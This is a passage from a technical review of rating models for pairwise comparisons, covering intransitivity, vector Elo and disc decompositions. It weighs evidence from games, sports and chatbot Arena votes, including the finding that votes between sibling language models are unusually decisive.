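A model whose loss is convex in the players' numbers cannot represent a cycle. Suppose it predicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. The three favored players have the same average numbers as their three opponents, because both groups consist of A, B and C. A matchup between the two averages is therefore between identical players, so the predicted win rate must be 50%. But a convex loss would require that win rate to be at least the geometric mean of the three original win rates, which is above 50%.

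Makhijani and Ugander's own model gives each player three attributes. Chance affects the contest on each attribute separately, and the player that wins at least two of the three wins the match. These values produce a cycle:

| Player | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A is ahead of B by 1 on two attributes and behind by 2 on the third, and the same gaps separate B from C and C from A. If each attribute follows the Bradley-Terry formula and the winner is whoever takes at least two attributes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 58% of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters. Rotating the attributes would change the predictions, so the model avoids rotational ambiguity, but the fit doesn't show what each attribute means.

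Makhijani and Ugander tested the model on seven elections, a set of joke ratings and matchups between Street Fighter characters, using three numbers per player for every model. Its cross-validated errors were about a third lower than those of the blade-chest model on the joke ratings and almost the same on the other datasets.

### Limiting the size of the whole matrix

This result doesn't apply to the convex model in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, by Sze Ming Lee and Yunxiao Chen, because the model fits the matchup matrix itself instead of numbers for each player. The model limits the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to C times the number of players. Each disc contributes twice its size to the nuclear norm, so this limits the total size of the discs.

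The algorithm starts with every matchup even. In each round, it changes the matrix to make the observed results more probable. If the total is then over the limit C, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every disc and drops any that reach zero. The fitting therefore determines the number of discs, and the analyst only has to choose C.

Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability,

average squared error in win probability ≤ constant × C / √(pn)

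where n is the number of players and p is the rate at which pairs meet, so that pn grows with the number of games per player. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Progress is slow at that rate, since halving the typical error allowed by the bound takes 16 times as many games per player. The theorem also assumes that all pairs meet at roughly similar rates, which is untrue of Arena. Lee and Chen note that a version with a different rate holds without this assumption.

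They tested the method on two sports, using half of the matches for training, 20% to choose C and 30% for testing.

| Data | Players | Pairs that met in training | Accuracy, Lee and Chen | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

Lee and Chen's model had 11% lower log loss than Bradley-Terry on the StarCraft II test matches and 3% higher log loss on the tennis ones. They attribute the tennis result to Bradley-Terry having fewer parameters. Another likely reason is that their limit applies to the whole matrix, including ordinary differences in strength, so tightening it pulls predictions toward even matches rather than toward Bradley-Terry's. For chatbot votes, where one score per model already fits well, penalizing only the cyclic component seems safer.

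They also report that 70% of all sets of three StarCraft II players violate transitivity in the fitted matrix. This is weak evidence of cycles, because their condition is close to strong stochastic transitivity, which three players can violate without forming a cycle, and because most of the estimates are for pairs that never met. If the entries of the matrix were independent random numbers, 75% of sets of three would violate the condition. The better predictions are stronger evidence that a single score per player cannot fully describe the StarCraft II results.

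### Shrinking only the departures from one score

Okahara and colleagues do the opposite, penalizing the cyclic component heavily while leaving the scores fairly free. Their Bayesian model separates the two with the Hodge decomposition. Constraining the scores to sum to zero makes both parts identifiable, unlike the coordinates of an arrow. A horseshoe prior then shrinks the cyclic part. One overall scale pulls all of its directions toward zero, and a separate scale for each direction lets those with strong support in the data avoid this shrinkage.

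In simulations with ten players, 20 games per pair and strong cycles, the model's 95% intervals for the log-odds contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model. The method also gives the probability that the results are transitive, which depends heavily on the amount of data. With 10,693 fights among ten canaries, every sample from the fitted distribution violated weak stochastic transitivity. With 503 contests among nine guanacos, the probability that weak stochastic transitivity held was 63%, and the finer distinctions in the middle of the order changed with the choice of prior.

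The model can also include known facts about a pair, as long as they change sign when the two players swap places. For the canaries, Okahara and colleagues used sex and whether the two birds were mates. For chatbots, an equivalent fact would be which of two sibling models is newer.

This model is hard to use on a full leaderboard for two reasons. It has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 cyclic parameters, or 8,128 for 129 models, and fitting it requires factorizing a matrix of that width at each of thousands of steps. More fundamentally, its estimates of cyclic effects for pairs that have never been compared depend mostly on the prior. When Okahara and colleagues hid some pairs in a 20-player simulation, observing more of the other pairs improved the estimated score differences for the hidden pairs but hardly affected their cyclic estimates.

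The same limit applies to the clustered model in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, by Harry Spearing and colleagues. For each pair of teams, the model adjusts the score difference by one of a few amounts, such as zero, plus 0.4 or minus 0.4. It estimates the number of amounts from the data, and it groups teams of similar strength. Spearing and colleagues fitted it to 70% of the games in each of nine American League seasons and predicted the rest, using 100 random splits per season. The table shows the reduction in log loss compared with tossing a coin, in millinats per game, for three of the seasons.

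| Season | Clustered model | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 64 | 23 | 33 | 31 |
| 2015 | 34 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 2018 | 73 | 46 | 48 | 51 |

The clustered model did best in all nine seasons, with a total gain 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. But a baseball league is close to ideal for it, because there were only 14 or 15 teams and every pair met at least about five times a season. When a pair never meets, the model's estimate for that pair is just its prior, so these results do not show that it could fill the gaps in Arena's matrix.

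### Three ways to hold out votes

The three tests on unseen votes that Bakshi and colleagues use detect different failures, and each can miss others.

| Held-out votes | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of all votes | The extra numbers fit chance results | The rating system has only memorized each pair |
| Every vote on some pairs | Patterns do not carry over to new matchups | Patterns change over time |
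| The latest votes | Patterns depend on the voters, prompts or pairings of one period | Errors on rare pairs, if the latest votes are mostly on common ones |

A table of observed win rates shows the difference between the first two tests. It predicts random held-out votes well for pairs of models compared thousands of times, but it cannot predict votes for a pair whose votes are all hidden. When hiding whole pairs, the analyst must leave enough votes to connect every model to the others.

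Testing on later votes requires more than one cutoff, because a single new release or rule change could decide the result. Bakshi and colleagues used four cutoffs between the 60th and 90th percentiles of time, each time training on the earlier votes and testing on the next tenth. They repeated the other two tests with five random splits.

### Signs of overfitting

Several patterns suggest that the extra dimensions are fitting noise:

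- Training loss keeps falling as the analyst adds arrows, but validation loss levels off or rises.
- The rating system beats Bradley-Terry on random votes but loses to it on hidden pairs.
- Results vary widely between random splits. In four of the nine baseball seasons, the blade-chest model's 95% range included splits on which it did worse than a coin toss. Bradley-Terry's never did.
- Fits from different starting points have almost the same training loss but pick different favorites for pairs that have not met.
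- Predictions are too extreme. To check, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the held-out results on the predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the predicted margins are too large.
- The fit contains more cycles than the data. The joke ratings contained 90 cyclic threes, but the blade-chest model fitted to them predicted 142.
- The extra dimensions reduce training loss about as much on votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, which contain no real cycles, as they do on the real votes.

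## How well the models predict games and sports

Most of the evidence on whether rating each player with several numbers instead of one improves predictions comes from games and sports. The effect there ranges from a gain of about five percentage points in accuracy to a clear loss.

### Designed counters and professional athletes

Chen and Joachims compared their blade-chest model with Bradley-Terry on held-out matches from two video games and from professional tennis. Blade-chest was about five percentage points more accurate at predicting the winner in StarCraft II, a two-player strategy game. It was little or no better than Bradley-Terry in tennis and in Dota 2, where teams of five compete.

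They attribute the difference partly to how the games are designed. The makers of StarCraft II build in a counter to every strategy, so that no single strategy wins against everyone. Dota 2 also has built-in counters, but the strengths and weaknesses of a team's five players partly average out. Professional tennis players tend to be all-rounders, because someone with an obvious weakness rarely reaches the tour. Seeded draws also keep the best players apart in the early rounds, so many matches pair a strong player with a much weaker one, and overall strength decides them.

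These explanations are plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Duan and colleagues, who reused the Dota 2 data, list 10,442 matches among 757 teams. Each team played about 28 matches on average, which is very few for learning several numbers about each team.

Blade-chest also recovered a table of matchups between 35 Street Fighter characters more closely than Bradley-Terry did. It improved only slightly on Bradley-Terry for human preferences among sushi, films and election candidates. These preferences are the most similar to chatbot votes, because a person compares the items instead of the items playing each other. When each person ranks the items, any cycle must come from combining different people's rankings, as in Condorcet's example.

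Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison on several of these datasets and on joke ratings, and reported how many of the possible three-way loops were cycles. The table also lists the average number of comparisons per pair.

| Data | Items | Comparisons per pair | Reported share of cycles | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, blade-chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, short list | 10 | 2,222 | 0% | 65.49% | 65.51% |
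| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% | 65.31% | 65.33% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% | 62.36% | 62.42% |
| Street Fighter characters | 35 | 8 | 23.86% | 53.29% | 53.29% |
| Sushi, long list | 100 | 5 | 26.87% | 65.82% | 65.91% |

The largest gain is 0.09 percentage points, which is smaller than the reported spread in the accuracies of 0.2 to 0.8 points. Duan and colleagues' model did at most 0.26 points better than blade-chest, which is also within the spread.

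They take the cycle counts as evidence that cycles are widespread. But the share of cycles falls steadily as the number of comparisons per pair rises, which is what chance would produce. The two largest shares are also impossible if every pair has a winner, because at most 12.9% of the possible loops among 100 items can then be cycles, counting both directions around each set of three items. The counts probably treat a tied pair as a win for both sides, and ties are common when a pair has only a few comparisons.

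### Payoff tables, chess and StarCraft II

Bertrand and colleagues tested the disc decomposition on payoff tables, which list the average result of each computer strategy against every other. As with their artificial games, the models had to predict a hidden 20% of the entries. Averaged over all the games, the disc decomposition had smaller errors than Elo and than their win-rate version of vector Elo. The gains were largest for Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, the games known for cycles. Adding discs did not help on Connect Four or on a small version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers could not explain why. On tables of pure noise, every added disc made the predictions worse.

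A payoff table is an easy case because it gives an average result for nearly every pair. Tang and colleagues object that real records consist of single wins and losses and that most pairs of players have never met.

Bertrand and colleagues also used games between humans. They had 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess, each between a player rated at least 2400 and another rated at least 2200, and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs of players who had met many times, then fitted a single disc. The chess disc was fully transitive with more than 80 meetings per pair, and nearly so with 60 or 70. The StarCraft disc was less transitive than the chess disc even with more than 200 meetings per pair.

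This agrees with what experts say about the two games, but the way players were selected limits the conclusions it supports. Raising the minimum number of meetings reduces noise but also changes which players remain. The chess result covers only very strong players, so it does not show whether ordinary players form cycles.

They also predicted hidden pairs on StarCraft II, where an unpenalized disc overfitted badly. They therefore added a penalty that pulls every player's consistency toward 1, which brings the disc closer to Bradley-Terry. With the penalty's strength chosen by cross-validation, the disc could predict better than Elo, but the improvement was much smaller than on the payoff tables.

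### Whether cycles concentrate at middling skill

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general account of where cycles occur. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with strength as the height and the extent of cycles as the width. It is narrow at both ends because the best strategies have few weaknesses and the worst lose to everything. In the middle, many strategies of similar overall strength beat one another in cycles.

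To measure the width, they use a method called Nash clustering:

1. Find the mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.
2. Put every strategy in that mixture into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest.

If one strategy beats all the others, it forms a cluster by itself. Rock, paper and scissors are all in the same cluster. A large cluster therefore indicates many strategies that counter one another.

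Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on very small boards and StarCraft II. For the board games, they generated about 1,000 programs per game, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead each program searched and the random numbers it used. Clusters were largest at intermediate strength. In Colonel Blotto, which they treat as a game made for theorists, clusters kept growing with strength.

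The StarCraft programs came from the training of AlphaStar, where each new program learned to beat the earlier ones. The earliest programs therefore lost to nearly everything, although none was trained to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow bottom of the StarCraft spinning top reflects how DeepMind trained the programs more than the game itself.

Games with many moves provably contain enormous cycles. Two players can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves while either could still win. Each then plays to win or to lose according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of results, so it can contain a cycle that includes every identity the code can express. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 identities, and Go for at least 2^1000. Nobody plays this way, so the proof doesn't show that real players form such cycles. It also cannot apply to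 chatbot battles, because the models cannot signal to each other.

Noise can produce the same shape. One of the artificial games that Czarnecki and colleagues include gives each strategy a single random score, then adds independent noise to every matchup. The noise is about half as large as a typical difference in score. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) points out that this game also counts as a spinning top. This is probably because most of the scores lie near the middle, and noise easily reverses a matchup between two strategies with similar scores.

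The same problem affects the main evidence from human players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in online games from Lichess and an older chess server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month, divided the rating scale into narrow ranges, treated each range as one player, and averaged the results between each pair of ranges. Both the cluster sizes and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020.

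We have three reasons to doubt that these are cycles between styles of play. First, a rating range averages over many people, whose styles should largely cancel out. Second, neighboring ranges are almost evenly matched (a gap of ten points gives an expected score of 51.4%), so chance often decides which one comes out ahead, and the count ignores the margin. Third, Sanjaya and colleagues filled cells with no games using the Elo prediction, which cannot produce a cycle by itself. Games are scarcest at the extremes of the scale, so the filling removes cycles there and leaves them in the middle. Cycles do peak at the same ratings as the number of players. The researchers suggest that cycles make it hard for players to improve beyond this level, but they do not compare their counts with what noise alone would produce.

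*JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar bulge for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using the same kind of rating ranges. It uses about 10,000 human games, so chance could have an even larger effect.

### Predicting the next game

Tang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on real results, using the eight datasets on which they had rejected the Bradley-Terry model. Each rating system predicted the games in order, updating its ratings after each result. Their vector Elo gave every player four arrows and no separate score. They also tested Glicko and TrueSkill, which give each player one strength and a measure of its uncertainty, so that a newcomer's rating can change quickly. The last system recorded the win rate for each pair, starting from an imaginary record of five wins each.

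The table shows the average log loss in millinats per game. A coin toss would score 693.

| Data | Players | Games per player | Elo | Best single-strength system | Vector Elo | Win rate of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 22,056 | 39 | 571.3 | 568.9 (Glicko) | 583.2 | 675.3 |
| Renju | 5,013 | 50 | 603.9 | 599.5 (TrueSkill) | 610.9 | 668.8 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 624.2 | 620.9 (TrueSkill) | 636.5 | 682.0 |
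| Go | 426,105 | 60 | 644.3 | 632.1 (TrueSkill) | 637.2 | not tested |
| Chess | 184,920 | 125 | 639.1 | 630.8 (TrueSkill) | 638.7 | not tested |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 201 | 673.0 | 673.0 (Elo) | 678.7 | 689.4 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 689.8 | 689.3 (Glicko) | 684.7 | 685.3 |
| Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 660.7 | 660.2 (Glicko) | 661.1 | 661.9 |

Hearthstone is the only dataset on which vector Elo beat every system that gives each player a single strength. On chess and Go it beat plain Elo, but TrueSkill did better. In those two games, tracking the uncertainty of a rating was more useful than tracking how a player does against particular opponents.

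### What extra numbers cost to learn

Tang and colleagues explain the results by splitting the loss into two parts:

average loss = loss of the best fixed ratings, chosen in hindsight + regret

Regret is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings along the way. A richer system can come closer to the true win rates, so its best fixed ratings have a lower loss, but it has more to learn, so its regret is higher. When each player has few games, the higher regret outweighs the lower loss and Elo predicts better, but regret shrinks with more games, and the richer system can then overtake Elo.

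A standard theorem about gradient descent on convex losses guarantees that Elo's average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. The guarantee holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or players change over time. Vector Elo's loss is not convex, so no such guarantee is known for it. In practice, the guarantee for Elo is loose. With the values Tang and colleagues use, it limits regret on Arena to about 200 millinats per vote, while Elo's whole advantage over a coin toss there is only 32 millinats.

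Simulations support the account better. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from win rates that had a clear order but were not additive. With 1,000 players and 200 games each, Elo predicted well, while vector Elo lost a lot of accuracy as it learned its ratings. With 100 players and 2,000 games each, richer systems could predict better than Elo. When the players' strengths drifted and each met opponents of similar rank, vector Elo got much worse and Elo still did reasonably well.

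The same pattern appeared in real games when the data included only very active players. Among 480 Go players with at least 5,000 games each, vector Elo predicted results better than Elo. It also did better on a dense set of results from eight chess variants, although that set mixes different games. A player may be excellent at one variant and poor at another, which breaks additivity for the same reason that a mixture of prompts can.

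Tang and colleagues put the change at roughly 1,000 games for every player in the data, or 2,000 appearances each, because every game involves two players. That figure may depend on their version of vector Elo, which starts every number between 0 and 0.1 and makes each update a multiple of the opponent's numbers. As a result, at the same learning rate, the first game between two newcomers changes vector Elo's prediction for a rematch only about a fortieth as much as it changes Elo's. They tuned the learning rate for each dataset, which offsets some of this. Still, part of the regret may come from the slow start and not from the number of things to learn. That would fit the hypothesis in the practical guide to vector Elo that faulty updates explain its poor record.

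The loss in hindsight can also mislead on sparse data, because the best fixed ratings are fitted to the same games they are scored on. On StarCraft II, vector Elo has about 154,000 more parameters than Elo to fit 427,042 games. By the rule of thumb for extra parameters, that alone would lower its loss in hindsight by about 180 millinats, even if the game had no cycles. A low loss in hindsight is therefore evidence of real structure only when the data are dense.

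Plenty of games per player is not enough if the wrong pairs meet. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in a clear order, from player 1 down to player 5. Only four pairs ever play:

| Matchup | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 99% |
| 2 over 4 | 70% |
| 4 over 5 | 51% |
| 3 over 5 | 99% |

Elo scores fit all four results exactly but predict that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98% of the time, when player 2 would actually win 60% of their games. More games between the same pairs would only increase confidence in the wrong prediction. Arrows would not correct it either, because these four pairs contain no loop.

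### Why the StarCraft II results disagree

Four tests on StarCraft II reach different conclusions about extra dimensions.

| Rating model | Results it had to predict | Compared with one score per player |
|---|---|---|
| Blade-chest with scores and a penalty | Held-out matches | About 5 points more accurate |
| Matchup matrix with a limit on its total size | Held-out matches among 1,958 players | 5.3 points more accurate, 11% lower log loss |
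| One disc with a penalty | Hidden pairs, among players who met often | Small gains |
| Four arrows, no scores and no penalty | Every next game among 22,056 players | 12 millinats worse |

Chen and Joachims ran the first test, Lee and Chen the second (described earlier), Bertrand and colleagues the third, and Tang and colleagues the fourth. The last two took their games from the same website, Aligulac, so the game cannot explain why they disagree.

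The order of training and prediction probably matters most. In the first three tests, the model is trained on a large body of results before it makes any predictions. In the fourth, it predicts from the first game, and its early mistakes count. Players average 39 games each, so a large share of the predictions concern players with few or no earlier results.

How well a model predicts also depends on how it represents overall strength. Blade-chest has a separate strength score for each player, and its penalty, like the disc model's, keeps it close to Bradley-Terry. The vector Elo in the fourth test has no separate scores, so its vectors have to capture overall strength before they can capture which players counter which.

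Holding out individual matches is also an easier test than holding out every match between a pair of players, because a flexible model can do well by memorizing each pair's other results. The gains were smaller when Bertrand and colleagues held out whole pairs.

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races with different units, and someone may play well against one race and badly against another. A few rating dimensions could also capture this pattern. Bertrand and colleagues combined the games regardless of race. A model given the players' races might capture much of the same effect with fewer parameters, but none of the four tests checked this.

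Together, the tests suggest that one score per player does not fully explain StarCraft II results, and that a restrained model can detect the deviations in past matches. They do not show that such a model would predict future matches better than Glicko.

### Decks and team compositions

More recent work on esports rates what players choose instead of the players. *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (2024) studies team compositions, the characters or cards that a side brings to a match. It aims to help designers find compositions that are too strong. A single rating can hide the fact that one composition counters another, and the number of steps needed to check every composition against every other for dominance grows with the cube of the number of compositions. The paper therefore groups compositions by their counter relationships.

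*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies rating and counter models to Age of Empires II, Hearthstone, Brawl Stars and League of Legends. Some of these games have many possible teams and few results for each. The Brawl Stars sample has 179,995 matches and 94,235 different team compositions, so each composition appears fewer than four times on average. In League of Legends, choosing five of 136 champions gives more than 350 million possible teams, too many for any record of matches to support a separate vector for each. A model has to calculate a team's vector from its members, so that a result for one team also informs predictions about others that share its characters.

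### Where extra dimensions paid off

In Hearthstone, a composition is a type of deck, and there are few enough types to rate each one directly. Vector Elo did best in this setting. The 27 deck types in Tang and colleagues' data form 351 pairs, with an average of 178 games each. Designers built the cards to counter one another, and a deck type changes much less than a human player who is learning. Elo beats a coin toss by only 3.3 millinats per game, while vector Elo beats it by 8.4, so most of what can be predicted depends on the matchup. A plain table of win rates does almost as well as vector Elo, because with this many games a model gains little by sharing information between pairs.

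Human games rarely combine these conditions. StarCraft II has counters, but most players have too few games for a rating system to learn those counters as results come in. Tennis has long records, but the tour selects players without obvious weaknesses, and their form changes over a career. Extra dimensions helped in such games mainly when researchers restricted the data to very active players or used penalties to keep the model close to a single score per player.

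Arena has many more battles per pair than most human games. Its 1.49 million battles average 181 per pair of models, almost the same as Hearthstone, though they are less evenly spread. A released model also changes less than a tennis player does. Yet vector Elo's loss was 0.4 millinats per vote worse than Elo's. Tang and colleagues found that even the best fixed ratings of each kind, chosen in hindsight, had nearly the same loss, so regret does not explain the result. The comparison is fair because, with so many votes per model, overfitting from vector Elo's extra parameters would lower its hindsight loss by only about 0.3 millinats. There were enough votes to detect counters as strong as those in Hearthstone, but vector Elo detected almost none.

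## How well the models predict votes between chatbots

Tang and colleagues tested vector Elo on Arena without separate scores or a penalty, and it had to predict votes while it was still learning. Bakshi and colleagues instead trained each of their richer rating models on a large body of votes, tuned its penalty on separate votes, and only then measured its predictions. The richer models still predicted votes hardly any better than one score per model. However, the same study found that one score per model does fail on votes between language models from the same lab.

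### Richer models on unseen votes

The main dataset has 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models, from April 2023 to August 2024. A second release has 135,634 votes on 53 newer language models, from April to July 2025, and includes the text of the answers. Bakshi and colleagues compared plain Bradley-Terry scores with three flexible models, which learn only from votes, and two small corrections, which use outside information about each pair.

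| Rating model | Extra numbers | What the extra numbers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Two arrows per model | 4 per model | Which models do well against which, including cycles |
| Covariance model | 4 per model | Which models tend to do well or badly together |
| Separate scale for each pair | 1 per pair | How lopsided the votes on that pair are for a given score gap |
| Lineage correction | 6 in total | Whether the two models are versions, sizes or other products of one lab |
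| Similarity correction | 4 or 6 in total | How alike the two models' answers look |

Every model predicted wins, losses and ties in the three tests described earlier, which hide random votes, whole pairs or the latest votes. None of the three flexible models improved on Bradley-Terry's loss of about 1,050 millinats per vote by more than 0.2 millinats overall. On hidden pairs, they predicted worse than Bradley-Terry.

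A gain of 0.2 millinats is small even for a weak cycle. Accounting for the weak three-voter cycle described earlier would improve predictions by 1.5 millinats per vote, or about 1 millinat if a third of votes are ties. If cycles that strong ran through the leaderboard in a pattern two arrows could describe, the arrows should have improved predictions several times more than they did.

*Inclusion Arena* (2025), which introduces a platform for rating language models inside real apps, suggests that disc decompositions may describe battles between language models more accurately than a single score. These results do not support that idea for Arena, though it is reasonable given how discs perform on games.

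### Votes between sibling models

Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labeled each pair of models by how closely the two are related. A version pair is two releases of one model, such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023. A size pair is two sizes or tiers from one generation, such as Llama 3 70B and 8B. Other pairs from the same lab form a third group, and the remaining pairs are labeled unrelated.

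They then gave each kind of relation a multiplier, k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs. When k is above 1, the better model wins votes by a larger margin than the scores imply. The scores and multipliers were estimated together, with ties left out.

| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
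|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For the two Llama 3 models mentioned earlier, the observed win rate was 64.7% and the implied rate was 60.3%. These are 0.61 and 0.42 in log-odds, so the multiplier for this pair is about 1.45. Under plain scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 votes.

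A simpler check gives similar results without estimating any multipliers. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. If one score per model were enough, the two would agree on average, giving a slope of 1. The slope is 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other pairs from one lab.

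Three checks suggest that Arena's sampling did not produce a false effect. Sampling was a concern because Arena shows a new model often just after launch, frequently against its predecessor, and both voters and models change over time. The multipliers barely changed when every model had a separate score for each week. Leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together does not make votes more decisive.

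The evidence from 2025 is weaker. Together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but for pairs with at least 50 votes, each multiplier's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. Even the larger log has version pairs from only 12 model families and size pairs from 21. More than a million votes do not make up for so few families, because the uncertainty is about whether other families behave the same way.

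A third dataset, MultiPref, avoids Arena's uneven pairing because it has about 500 comparisons for every pair of its six models. It gives a size multiplier of 1.47, but that estimate comes from a single pair of models, and its interval runs from 0.83 to 2.37.

### A misfit without cycles

Positive multipliers like these cannot create a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, then A's score is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's. A's score is therefore higher than C's, so A also beats C, whatever the multiplier for that pair. The results are transitive, but they are not additive unless the multipliers happen to cancel.

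The predicted win rates can still break strong stochastic transitivity, even when one ranking agrees with every matchup. Suppose A has a score of 0.6, its older version B has 0.1, and an unrelated model C has 0. With a version multiplier of 1.37, A beats B 66.5% of the time but beats C only 64.6% of the time, even though C is slightly weaker than B.

The tests described earlier would include this misfit in the cyclic component. If we add an unrelated model whose score lies between those of the two Llama models, the log-odds around the loop of three sum to 0.19 instead of zero. The Hodge decomposition would assign a third of that sum to each matchup as a remainder, even though the three models have a clear order.

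Arrows are also a poor way to describe this pattern. They work best when one pattern affects many players, as when a few strategies counter many others. Here, each family departs from its scores independently, so knowing that votes between two Llama models are unusually decisive gives no information about two Gemini models. An exact description would take roughly one arrow per family. Two arrows per model cannot cover a dozen families, and each additional arrow must be learned from the votes.

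Related models explain only a small part of the total misfit. Votes in the large log vary 1.71 times as much as independent votes would, so the chi-square statistic, the usual measure of misfit, is about 1,800 above its expected value across 2,650 pairs. The three multipliers account for about 178 of that, or roughly a tenth. The full excess is equivalent to about 0.8 millinats per vote, close to the 0.9 that Xing estimated from a much smaller sample.

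The other nine tenths could come from people who vote many times, from changes over time, or from real patterns between particular chatbots. If lasting patterns exist, the flexible rating models did not capture enough of them to improve predictions noticeably.

### Why votes between near-copies are decisive

The economist Gerard Debreu described this effect in 1960 with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them compares the few details that differ, so a slightly better recording often wins. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste, and listeners' choices are more evenly divided.

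A statistical version of the idea treats the appeal of each answer as the model's score plus a random part. If two models' random parts tend to rise and fall together, they partly cancel in a comparison, and the difference in scores decides more of the votes. With correlation ρ between the random parts, and none between unrelated models, the multiplier is

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

Multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 therefore correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. Unrelated models are probably also correlated, because labs use similar data and methods, and in that case the true correlations are higher.

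Bakshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the text of the answers. They measured similarity of wording by how many words two answers share, giving more weight to rare words. In the 2025 votes, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied decisiveness by 1.12. Once the statistical model included wording, knowing how the two chatbots were related added almost nothing. In a release of 106,134 votes from mid-2024, similarity of formatting was a better predictor than wording, and knowing how the chatbots were related still helped. In both releases, similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well than surface similarity.

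This goes against the simplest version of Xing's explanation, in which voters with limited attention overlook differences that are hard to notice. If that were so, votes between near-copies should be closer to even, but they are more decisive. Related models tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions of a model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Limited attention might explain the extra ties, but not why the remaining votes are so one-sided.

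The effect could also arise without voters comparing details, if sibling models are strong and weak on the same prompts. Suppose a new version is better than the old one by 0.5 in log-odds on every prompt, so it wins 62% of votes. Against an unrelated model, it is ahead by 2.5 on half the prompts and behind by 1.5 on the other half. Its average lead is still 0.5, but it wins only 55% of votes. Mixing the prompts moves the unrelated pair closer to even, which makes the sibling pair look decisive by comparison.

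### A choice among three answers

To test these explanations, Bakshi and colleagues needed choices with more than two options, which Arena does not offer. If each model has one score in Luce's sense, the odds of choosing one answer over another should not depend on what else is available. If people choose as in Debreu's example, a near-copy of an answer should take votes mainly from that answer.

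Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Arena. Four language models from different labs (GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) then judged which of two or three anonymous answers was best. In the main comparison, each set of three contained an answer from one model, an answer from an unrelated model, and a third from either the first model's sibling or another unrelated model about as strong as the sibling. The experiment produced 138,400 judgments.

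With the sibling present, the log-odds of the outsider over the first model were 0.10 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16. A shift of that size would turn an even split into 52.5 to 47.5. But comparing choices on the same prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, with an interval that included zero. The shift was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, while the other two judges showed no clear shift in that direction.

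The siblings also tended to win on the same prompts. Their success across prompts correlated at 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Mixing prompts is therefore probably part of the explanation, at least for these judges, though similarity may still directly affect some judges' votes.

The evidence from people is weaker. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. The expected shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69).

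### Learning the correlations from votes

Instead of labeling models by lab, an analyst can try to learn from the votes which ones resemble each other. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, do this with the covariance model in the table above. Each language model has a score and a random part, and the rating model estimates how the random parts vary together. The spread of the difference between A and B is

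spread² = A's variance + B's variance − 2 × their covariance

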